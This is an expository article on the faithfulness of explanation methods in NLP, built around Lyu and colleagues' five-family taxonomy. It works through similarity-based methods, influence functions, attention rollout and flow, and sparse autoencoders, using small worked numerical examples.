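# Five families of methods for explaining a model's predictions faithfully

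## Faithfulness and the five kinds of evidence about a decision

Explanation methods in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, are techniques for finding out why a model gave a particular output for a particular text. The models here are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose numerical settings, called weights, are determined by training rather than by a programmer's rules. With some older kinds of model, a reader can see the reason directly. A decision tree, for example, is a chain of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the word "advertisement" appears more than twice. A neural network has a very large number of weights and no such rules to read.

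Suppose a model that sorts film reviews into positive, negative and neutral correctly labels "This movie is great. I love it." as positive. Why did it make that prediction? The example comes from *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, posted as a preprint in 2022 and published in revised form in *Computational Linguistics* in 2024. The survey covers more than 110 explanation methods, grouped into five families.

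Most people would answer that the reviewer wrote "great" and "love". Those words are a good reason for a person to call the review positive, and the model may have relied on them too, but the correct label does not establish that it did. Neural networks readily pick up shortcuts in their training data. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, as "it rains heavily today" implies "it rains today". Lyu and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Poliak and colleagues that a model given only the second sentence, and therefore unable to compare the two, still does decently.

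### From words to a label

The model first cuts the review into *tokens*, such as "great", "love" and the full stops. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a *vector*, which is a list of numbers. A *layer* is a stage of computation that takes in the vectors from the previous stage and passes on new ones. The network in Lyu and colleagues' example has a stack of twelve large blocks of this kind.

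A *representation* is the vector a layer uses to encode a token or a whole text. In a late layer, the representation of "great" also contains information about the surrounding words, which earlier layers have mixed in. Each layer consists of many small units, and a unit's *activation* is its value on a given input. The model computes the label from a single representation in the final layer, that of a special marker token that stands for the whole text.

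A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one of the input numbers changes by a tiny amount. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and some explanation methods also use them. A *training example* is one of the texts, usually with its correct label, that the model learned from.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its prediction, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. Researchers in the field often conflated the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating them and traces the phrase "faithful interpretability" to Harrington and colleagues in 1985.

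Either quality can occur without the other, as Lyu and colleagues show with two extreme cases. In the first, someone asks why the model called the review positive and receives a copy of all the model's weights. The copy is perfectly faithful because it leaves out nothing about how the model works, but it is useless to a human reader. In the second, someone asks readers which words would have led *them* to call the review positive and presents their answer, "great" and "love", as an explanation of the model. The readers will find this fully convincing, but the list has nothing to do with the model and would be the same however the model had made its prediction.

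So neither agreement nor disagreement with human judgement can settle whether an explanation is faithful. For example, an explanation might give most of the credit for a sentiment prediction to "the" and "a", and very little to "awesome" and "great". The explanation may be wrong, or the model may really rely on "the" and "a" because of some accident in its training data. Discarding the explanation because it looks silly risks missing the kind of fault that explanation methods exist to find.

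An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The explanation's accuracy then has legal consequences, and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

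Showing that an explanation helps people does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words as important when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the highlighted content words more, so they get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, even though none of the highlights are based on what mattered to the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, the degree to which an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility, which seems right.

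Researchers in the field admit that faithfulness is loosely defined. "What led the model to its prediction" has no agreed formal meaning, so people have tended to define faithfulness by whichever test they ran, and the tests do not always give the same result. Sun still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a working definition in which an explanation is faithful if reading it makes people better at guessing the model's answers to similar inputs.

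Jacovi and Goldberg suggest instead treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

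### What a model encodes and what it uses

It is easy to confuse why a model made a prediction with what information the model encodes. A translation model may encode a sentence's grammatical structure, so that a researcher can read it off the model's representations, without using that structure to translate. Lyu and colleagues cite Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who found that language models encoded features such as tense and number even when these were irrelevant to the task's labels.

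In the film review, a researcher might find that the representation of "love" carries the information that the word is a verb. That would not show whether the model used this information when it output "positive". Such findings usually come from probing, which means training a small separate classifier to read a property out of the representations. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probing identifies correlations without establishing that the model uses them. An explanation of a prediction has to establish that the model used the information.

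### Where the five families come from

Before this taxonomy, most surveys covered a single class of techniques, such as analyzing individual neurons or tracing predictions to training examples. Belinkov and Glass (2019) took a wider view but focused mainly on what models encode. Danilevsky and colleagues (2020) reviewed explanation methods across NLP and arranged them along five axes. Lyu and colleagues set out to refine this scheme.

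Researchers have used the term "saliency methods" inconsistently. According to *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), Simonyan and colleagues (2013) proposed using the gradient of an image classifier's output with respect to each pixel to compute a "saliency map" of the image. Some researchers then used "saliency methods" for all gradient-based methods. Others, including Bastings and Filippova (2020), also used it for methods that delete or change parts of the input.

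Lyu and colleagues object that the term "saliency map" describes only the form of the result, which is a set of importance scores for input features (parts of the input, such as tokens). All five families contain methods that produce such scores, so a reader who knows that a coloured-in sentence is a saliency map still does not know whether it was made by taking a derivative or deleting a word. Other taxonomies list "example-based", "local" and "global" as alternatives, although an explanation can be both example-based and local.

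Their remedy is to describe each family by several separate properties. The first is when the explanation arises. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, while a model produces a *built-in* explanation as it predicts. The second is how much access the method needs. A *black-box* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a *white-box* method also needs its internal structures and representations. The third is scope. A *local* explanation covers a single prediction or a few close to it, while a *global* one describes how the model behaves across the whole range of its data. The fourth is the unit of explanation, which is the kind of thing a prediction is attributed to: input features, interactions between features, training examples, or concepts, a word that different authors use for anything from phrases to high-level properties. The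 background chapter of *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still organises the field by intrinsic (built-in) versus post-hoc methods, local versus global scope, and the object of explanation.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 for models that are interpretable by design. Their built-in explanations can look safer than post-hoc ones, which have the standing weakness of depending on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* notes. But Jacovi and Goldberg insist that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs its tokens against one another. Researchers had assumed attention was interpretable by nature until a series of papers in 2019 cast doubt on that assumption.

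Lyu and colleagues ask how far faithfulness motivates the design of each family, and which methods within a family face which problems. They decline to say which family is the most faithful. They argue that the methods within each family differ too much for a sweeping verdict to be fair, and that there is no universally accepted standard for making one.

### Five answers about one review

What separates the families is the kind of evidence that someone would bring to the question about the film review.

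A **similarity-based method** finds the training examples whose representations are closest to the review's. It might return "The movie is awesome" and "The TV show is great". The evidence is their similarity to the review in the model's learned representation space, and the explanation is that the model treats the review as it treats those examples.

**Analysis of model-internal structures** examines activity inside the network as it makes the prediction. A researcher might draw a heat map of the attention weights in a late layer and find that "great" and "love" have the highest weights among the ordinary words. The evidence is that these words received the most weight at that point in the computation.

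**Backpropagation-based methods** score each token by working backwards from the output. They either compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to each token or use special rules to pass a quantity called relevance back through the layers to the tokens. If "great" and "love" get the largest values, researchers infer that slightly changing them, for example to "good" and "like", would have lowered the model's confidence.

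In **counterfactual intervention**, the researcher makes a change and runs the model again. For example, they can hide "great" or replace it with "OK", then compare the probability of "positive" before and after. A large drop is evidence that the word mattered.

For **self-explanatory models**, the evidence is either an explanation that the model outputs or the model's own structure. Such a model might output "positive" along with a sentence citing "great" and "love" as signs that the reviewer liked the film, or it may be designed so that a person can follow its steps.

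Three of these answers, from the heat map, the gradients and the model's own account, pick out the same two words, "great" and "love". This agreement offers limited reassurance because the example is easy and any human reader would have named those words too. Each kind of evidence bears on the decision only if a further assumption holds. The table lists these assumptions, condensed from the problems that Lyu and colleagues discuss for each family, alongside the properties in their comparison.

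| Family | Evidence | Assumption that must hold | Post-hoc or built-in | Access | Scope | Unit of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based methods | Resemblance to training examples | The model reasons alike about inputs that it represents alike | Post-hoc | White-box | Local | Examples, concepts |
| Analysis of model-internal structures | Activity inside the model | What is active, or gets high weight, affects the prediction | Post-hoc | White-box | Local, global | Features, interactions |
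| Backpropagation-based methods | Gradients or relevance flowing back from the output | The quantity that reaches a feature measures its contribution | Post-hoc | White-box | Local | Features, interactions |
| Counterfactual intervention | The effect of a change | The changed input is still a fair test, and features can be judged apart from one another | Post-hoc | Black-box, white-box | Local, global | Features, examples, concepts |
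| Self-explanatory models | The model's own account or structure | The prediction really depends on that account, or the parts do what their names suggest | Built-in | White-box | Local, global | Features, examples, concepts |

A method can work exactly as designed and still mislead if the assumption fails. For example, a heat map can display attention weights with complete accuracy, but no improvement to the heat map will show whether those weights influenced the word "positive".

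The access column matters because most outsiders who examine a commercial system can only send it text and read its output. They can delete or replace words in the input, but they cannot compute a gradient or inspect a layer. The entry for self-explanatory models is a poor fit for some models in that family, because when a language model writes out its reasoning before its answer, a reader needs only the text.

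### A function with two sufficient words

On a real network it is hard to tell why two methods disagree about a word, because nobody knows independently what the network did. A very small function avoids this difficulty:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

Let x1 be 1 if the review contains "great" and 0 if it doesn't, and define x2 the same way for "love". The model's output, f, is the smaller of 1 and x1 + x2. An output of 1 means "positive", and 0 means there is no evidence for "positive". For whole words, f behaves like a logical "or": it is 1 if either or both words are present and 0 if both are missing. But f also has values in between (inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.7), which matters for any method that works by making tiny changes to the inputs.

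Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with this behaviour to illustrate a problem they call saturation, in which the inputs have already brought the output to its maximum, so increasing them further has no effect on it. One can build the network with a single hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and subtract that value from 1 to get the output.

No real sentiment model is this simple. But because f is fully known, two methods that give "great" different scores must define a contribution differently. For the review, x1 and x2 are both 1 and the output is 1. "Great" and "love" were each sufficient for that output, and neither was necessary. Anyone who wants a single number for the contribution of "great" has to decide which of these facts it should express.

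## Similarity-based methods: explaining by training examples the model represents alike

Similarity-based methods explain a model's prediction by pointing to training examples that the model represents as similar to the input, much as a doctor might justify a diagnosis by describing earlier patients with the same symptoms. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) connects this approach with case-based reasoning, in which a person handles a new problem by recalling the most similar old one and adapting its solution.

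The way networks compute supports this method better than the analogy with doctors, which is weak on its own because a neural network may work nothing like a doctor. Once a layer has produced its representation of a review, that representation is usually the only input to the later layers. Two reviews with exactly the same vector at that point must then get the same label. If their vectors are merely close, the outputs will usually be close too, because a small change in the input usually makes a small change in the output. A training review whose vector is very close to the test review's is therefore evidence of how the rest of the network handles such a vector.

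### Finding the nearest cases

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself as the measure of distance between cases. They had medicine in mind, where it matters that people can understand a complex model's predictions. For the film review, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run every training review through the finished model and save its vector from the last hidden layer, the layer just before the output.
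2. Run the test review through the model and take its vector from the same layer.
3. Measure the distance from the test vector to every saved vector, and return the *k* training reviews with the smallest distances, where *k* is a number that the user chooses.

This method needs no retraining, and it works for any network, because every network has representations to compare. The third step takes the most computation, since a naive search compares the test review with the whole training set, but faster approximate searches exist.

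Similarity-based methods compare the model's representations of texts because comparing the texts directly would give the same answer for every model. For example, a measure of word overlap would return the same training reviews for two sentiment models even if they worked in completely different ways.

The function min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 is 1 if a review contains "great" and x2 is 1 if it contains "love", shows how similarity on the raw inputs can differ from similarity in the model's representation. Its network has one hidden unit, max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). On the raw inputs, a review with both words is at distance 1 from a review with only one of them and 1.41 from a review with neither. On the hidden unit, reviews with either word or both have the value 0, so the network gives them the same output, while a review with neither has the value 1. A similarity-based explanation of "This movie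 is great. I love it." would therefore return training reviews with either word or both, all at distance zero. This accurately reflects what the network does but contains no score for "great", although a careful reader could work out from the returned reviews that either word alone is enough.

### The metric can change the answer

Which training example is nearest depends on the metric. Suppose the test review has the vector (1, 1), training review A has (2, 2) and training review B has (1, 0). Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is 1.41 to A and 1 to B, so B is nearest. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1.0 for A, which points in the same direction as the test vector, and 0.71 for B, so A is nearest. If A is a positive review and B a negative one, the choice of metric determines whether the explanation supports the prediction.

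A third common measure is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It gives 4 for A and 1 for B. Another training review, C, at (9, −3), points well away from the test vector, with a cosine of only 0.45. Its dot product is still the highest of the three, at 6, because C is long.

All of these metrics count everything that a representation encodes, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose the network labels an input "positive" or "negative" based only on the sign of the first coordinate. A test vector of (1, 5) is then at Euclidean distance 2 from (−1, 5), which gets the opposite label, and at distance 5 from (1, 0), which gets the same label. Cosine similarity also ranks (−1, 5) as closer. Poché and colleagues note that methods do not always check whether the model gives the neighbour the same label as the test input, which is confusing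 for a user who expects the example to support the prediction.

### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

One way to guarantee that the neighbours matter is to have them decide the label. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) train a network in the usual way and then replace its prediction step. At every layer, they find the training examples closest to the test input by cosine similarity (75 in their experiments) and look up these examples' labels. For each possible label, they count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.

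Suppose a network has three layers and *k* is 5. In the first layer, four of the five neighbours are positive reviews, and in the other two layers all five are. Of the fifteen neighbours, one counts against the label "positive" and fourteen count against "negative". Papernot and McDaniel compare these counts with the counts for a set of held-out examples with known labels. If 60 of 100 held-out examples had at least one neighbour against their correct label, "positive" scores 0.60. If none had fourteen or more, "negative" scores 0. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and that score, called *credibility*, indicates how well the training data support the prediction.

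On three image datasets, the new classifier's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Credibility was also low, as it should be, when Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to a model trained on handwritten digits. It averaged 6%, while the ordinary network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to text, using the model's own predictions as the stored labels. For one of their networks, accuracy on film-review sentiment went from 86.7% to 86.6%. They also scored each word by how much deleting it reduced the share of neighbours with the predicted label. These scores picked out an average of 3.65 words per sentence, against 5.79 for the usual method, which measures the drop in the model's confidence. They also worked better for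 words that change their meaning in context. Wallace and colleagues built 66 positive examples with phrases like "terribly impressive" and ranked each sentence's words from most negative to most positive. The confidence method gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, close to the most negative word, and the neighbour method gave it 7.9.

But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbour method may give no word any importance when a review expresses its sentiment several times. For example, if we remove "great" from the film review with "great" and "love", its neighbours may well still all be positive reviews.

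If a classifier predicts by counting neighbours, listing those neighbours accurately explains how it reached its label. But the list explains this new classifier, not necessarily the original network, because two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can still disagree about particular reviews or agree for different reasons. Networks built around learned prototypes, which belong with the self-explanatory models, avoid this problem by including the comparison from the start of training.

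*SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) retrieves phrases instead of whole examples. It uses a parser to cut the training sentences into phrases, stores a vector for each phrase, and returns the 5 or 10 phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the test sentence. For a restaurant review containing "the good soup", it might return "great food" and "excellent taste". The retrieval layer trains together with the classifier. On a film-review dataset, accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.8% for the same network without the added layers.

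The design gives only limited support to Rajagopal and colleagues' description of the retrieved phrases as the ones that most influenced the prediction. An ordinary classification layer computes the label from the sentence's vector, while the phrase layer has its own output and its own term in the training objective. The phrases can therefore shape the network during training, but they aren't used to compute the label for a given sentence.

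Their test of the explanations has a similar gap. They trained a second classifier on the explanations alone, and the retrieved phrases predicted the label better than the full text, which scored 0.90. The phrases are therefore informative about the label, but "excellent taste" would be informative about a positive review's label even if it had played no part in the prediction.

### Which similarity measure works best

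In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using both simple models and deep networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test examples. The tests check minimal requirements, so they are better at ruling measures out than at showing that one is good.

The first test, for faithfulness, ranks all the training examples by their similarity to a test example, once using the trained model and once using a copy with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure doesn't reflect what the model learned. The other two tests are for plausibility. One checks whether the most similar training example has the label that the model predicted. The other merges the classes into two big ones, trains a model on those, and checks whether the most similar training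 example comes from the same original class as the test example. For example, if the model classifies a cat as an animal, the most similar example should be another cat, because a frog would be a poor explanation.

Some similarity measures compare *gradients of the loss*. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and its gradient with respect to the weights gives the direction in which training on that example would change them. Two examples are similar in this sense if training on either would change the weights in the same direction.

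| Measure | Depends on the trained model? | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
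| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last two columns give average success rates. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. They found that dot products do badly because of the problem illustrated by training review C above. A few training examples have extremely long vectors, and the dot product returned these repeatedly, whatever the test example was.

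The near-perfect 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because the gradients are computed using the labels. Hanawa and colleagues show that for a simple one-layer classifier, the cosine of gradients is the cosine between the inputs multiplied by a term that compares the model's errors on the two examples, where an error is the model's probabilities minus the label. With two classes, this term is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, which helps the measure find examples with the right label. On the harder test, with the original classes, the errors alone did no better than chance, so the rest of the gradient must contribute to the result there. But the cosine of gradients scored only slightly higher than the cosine on all hidden layers (0.753 against 0.738), and the results varied by far more than that difference.

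### Influence functions ask a different question

An influence function also returns training examples, but it estimates how the prediction would have changed without them. Lyu and colleagues therefore classify it as a counterfactual intervention method, even though its output can look just like a list of neighbours.

The direct way to find out whether a training review mattered is to delete it, train the model again and compare. Doing this for every review would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed an approximation from statistics. It gives the effect on the test example's loss of slightly increasing the weight of a training example z:

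I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example and ∇L(z_test) is the gradient on the test example. H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more influence to an example that pushes the weights in a direction where the loss on the rest of the training data rises slowly. With n training examples, removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n.

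Take a model that outputs the same number, θ, whatever the input. Its loss on an example with true value y is ½(θ − y)², and its three training examples have the values 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to their average, 3. Each gradient is θ − y and the Hessian is 1. For a test case with the true value 2, the formula and actual retraining give these changes in the test loss:

| Removed example | Estimated change | Actual change |
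|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.63 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

The formula gets the order right but the sizes wrong, because it is built for small changes and removing one of three examples is a large change. The training example with value 1 is more helpful than the one that matches the test case exactly, because it does more to offset the 6.

Koh and Liang found the same kind of difference in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the model less sure that a test image was a 7, and comparing pixels with a dot product missed this. The result is evidence that a similarity measure that takes little compute can be a poor substitute for influence, but it covers only raw pixels, and hidden representations might do better or worse. In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, influence functions found a training example of the predicted class only 37%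 of the time. That is a failure for a similarity-based explanation, but an example can influence a prediction without resembling the test input or sharing its label.

To explain a prediction in NLP, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) measures the loss against the label the model predicted. It flips the sign of the influence score, so a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence.

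#### How reliable are the estimates?

The derivation assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest possible loss, and that the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks violate both assumptions, so Koh and Liang fit a bowl-shaped approximation around the point where training stopped. They then compared their estimates with the results of removing examples and retraining. The estimates matched these results closely for a simple digit classifier, and Koh and Liang report that they remained informative for a small convolutional network.

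In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates agree considerably less with retraining as networks get deeper. Agreement also depends on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. In one experiment, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.47 with a weight decay of 0.03 and 0.72 with 0.075. This is a problem when explaining a finished model, because its developers have already chosen the weight decay, probably for other reasons.

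The retraining check has its own problems. Researchers usually remove one example and continue training from the already trained network. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that this procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning. Deep networks are also sensitive to their starting weights and to the order of the training data, so a retrained network can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the removed example. A low correlation might therefore reflect a bad estimate, a bad check, or both.

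These checks don't settle whether influence functions are reliable in large language models. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write out, and its inverse has to be approximated. Checking the estimates by retraining such a model once for each removed example is unrealistic. The best evidence from smaller networks suggests that the estimates get worse with depth. Even for BERT, a much smaller language model, Lyu and colleagues consider the claim that influence functions are "inherently faithful" poorly supported, because the NLP study made only a qualitative sanity check, without a baseline.

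### Which cases are alike, and why

Similarity-based methods identify which cases a model represents alike, but not which features make them alike. If the nearest case to a red, round object is another red, round object, a person may assume that colour mattered when the model was responding to shape. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) warned that a user shown only the nearest neighbour may not see why it is relevant. Poché and colleagues describe one response, which is to compute feature scores for every example and search for training examples with similar scores. This helps only if the feature scores are faithful.

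In an example from Papernot and McDaniel, an image model labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had connected this error with his skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the "basketball" class showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. In many, the players' white clothes and arm positions also matched the photograph. Any of these similarities could have been the reason for the prediction. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket". This was evidence that the ball mattered, which the neighbours had only suggested. Because the neighbours came only from the predicted class, they also could not have shown whether the photograph was just as close to images from another class.

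The method also can only show examples from the training set. If none of them is much like the test input, the nearest one may be far away and have little bearing on the prediction.

In user studies that Poché and colleagues cite, people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, and human judges rated Rajagopal and colleagues' explanations as more understandable and trustworthy than several alternatives. These results are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but there is much less evidence that they are faithful. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on whether the highlighted words looked right to a person. Lyu and colleagues note that the *SelfExplain* study measured how well people could predict the model's output, but reported only the difference the explanations made, not the scores themselves. Hanawa and colleagues' random-weights test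 can rule out a measure that doesn't depend on the model, but a measure that passes may still return the wrong examples. A more direct test would be to make the same edit to a review and its nearest neighbour, such as replacing "great" with "dull" in both, and see whether the two predictions change together.

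## Analysis of model-internal structures: neurons, attention and learned features

Nearest neighbours show which reviews a model represents alike, but not how it computed the label. Analysis of model-internal structures examines that computation, which anyone with the model's weights can record. The strongest argument for this approach is that the computation alone produces the prediction, so whatever led the model to "positive" must be somewhere in its activations and weights. The recorded activations come from the model's run on the original review, while other methods provide less direct evidence. Deleting "great" creates a different review, possibly one unlike anything in the training data, and a gradient describes the effect of a tiny hypothetical change.

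They also take little extra computation to get, because the model computes them anyway. Lyu and colleagues add that attention can show interactions between tokens, such as "not" and "great", while many other methods only score tokens individually. A finding about one part of a network can also hold for many inputs. Once researchers know what a unit responds to, they can use that knowledge on every review, whereas they would need a new list of neighbours or word scores for each one.

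This works well for the network that computes min(1, x1 + x2). Its one hidden unit is active only if "great" and "love" are both missing, which explains every prediction the network can make. But someone who looked only for active units would miss the explanation for the film review, where the output is 1 because the hidden unit is at 0.

### Single neurons

Early work in this family looked at individual units, usually called *neurons*. In 2015, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei studied a language model that read text one character at a time. When they coloured each character by a single neuron's activation, they found one neuron that switched on inside quotation marks. Others were active inside if-statements in code or towards the end of a line. Such a model would plausibly keep track of these things, since it can't predict a closing quotation mark without some record that a quotation is open.

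Researchers can also start from a neuron and look for the inputs that activate it. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022) describes two ways to do this. One is to search a dataset for the inputs that activate the neuron most, which can only find what the dataset contains. The other is to construct an input, adjusting it until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. This method isn't limited to the dataset, but one study cited in the paper found that real examples can better help people predict what a neuron will respond to.

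A description of a neuron can also be scored by how much it overlaps with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron is active on 40 characters of a text, 50 characters are inside quotation marks, and 30 are both. Then 60 characters meet at least one of the two conditions, so the description "inside quotation marks" scores 30/60, or 0.5. It would score 1 if the neuron were active on exactly the quoted characters.

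Many neurons don't fit any single description, because they respond to several unrelated things. Räuker and colleagues called these neurons *polysemantic* and treated their cause as an open question. A leading explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across many neurons.

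For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: legal text as (1, 0), DNA sequences as (0, 1) and praise as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron has the value 1 for legal text and 0.6 for praise, so it responds to both. This overlap does the network little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, but anyone studying the neuron alone is likely to describe it wrongly or incompletely. The neuron may also be unimportant, since Räuker and colleagues note that networks contain neurons that can be removed without harm.

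### Attention weights

Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens. If the vectors entering a layer are x₁ to xₙ, attention computes a new vector for position i:

yᵢ = aᵢ₁ f(x₁) + aᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + aᵢₙ f(xₙ)

Here f is a learned transformation that is the same for every token. The attention weights aᵢ₁ to aᵢₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so yᵢ is a weighted average. The model computes new weights for every text, and each layer usually has several *heads*, each with its own set of weights.

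High weights on "great" and "love" in the film review look like an explanation because the model computes the label from the marker token's vector, and the weights set how much each token counts towards that vector. If "great" has a weight of 0.4 and "movie" has 0.05, "great" counts eight times as much.

The formula suggests two reasons for caution beyond the doubts that researchers raised in 2019. A weight multiplies f(x), which may be large or small. And in a late layer, the vector that gets the weight for "great" already mixes that word with the rest of the review.

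### Following attention through every layer

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addresses the mixing problem by tracing attention back to the input. Its first method, *attention rollout*, treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes from one token to another.

For example, a model with two layers might process a text with two tokens. In the first layer, token 1 gives attention weights of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to token 2, while token 2 gives 0.4 to token 1 and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, token 1 gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to token 2. Based on the last layer alone, token 1's final vector appears to be 90% token 1 and 10% token 2.

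The calculation also has to include the *residual connection*, which adds each layer's input to its output and so carries a token's old vector forward. Abnar and Zuidema do this by averaging each row of weights with a row that gives all the weight to the token itself. In matrix terms, they average the attention matrix with the identity matrix:

- In the first layer, (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.4), and (0.4, 0.6) becomes (0.2, 0.8).
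- In the second layer, (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.95, 0.05).

Rollout then multiplies the weights along each path back to an input token and adds up the products. Token 1 gets 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58, and token 2 gets 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The 58/42 split is much more even than 90/10 because the first layer had already mixed a lot of token 2 into token 1's representation.

Their second method, *attention flow*, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 gets 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. These add up to more than 1 because the method computes the maximum flow to each token separately.

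Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They compared each method's ranking of the tokens with two other measures of importance. One replaces each token with an "unknown" marker and records the change in the prediction, and the other uses gradients. They also ran the gradient comparison on a sentiment model. The table gives the average rank correlations for the final layer, where 1 is perfect agreement.

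| Task and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, replacing tokens | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The first row shows a large improvement. But on sentiment, the task closest to the film review, all three methods are almost unrelated to the gradients. The comparison also can't show that rollout is faithful unless gradients or token replacement are themselves faithful, and Lyu and colleagues doubt that gradients can serve as a gold standard.

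The traces can still suggest why a model made an error. In one misclassified sentence, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and making that noun singular flipped the prediction.

Rollout gives the same scores whichever label the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it cannot show whether "great" counted for "positive" or against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors change. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, which biases both methods towards the start of the text unless the user corrects for it.

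Flow also requires a lot of computation. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation for rollout by about 4 and for flow by about 16, according to Abnar and Zuidema's estimates. *AtMan* (2023) found that flow required too much computation to evaluate on large language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to do this, trained on activation vectors from one layer of the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each number in z by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

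‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the numbers in z, times a constant λ that sets how strongly to favour short descriptions.

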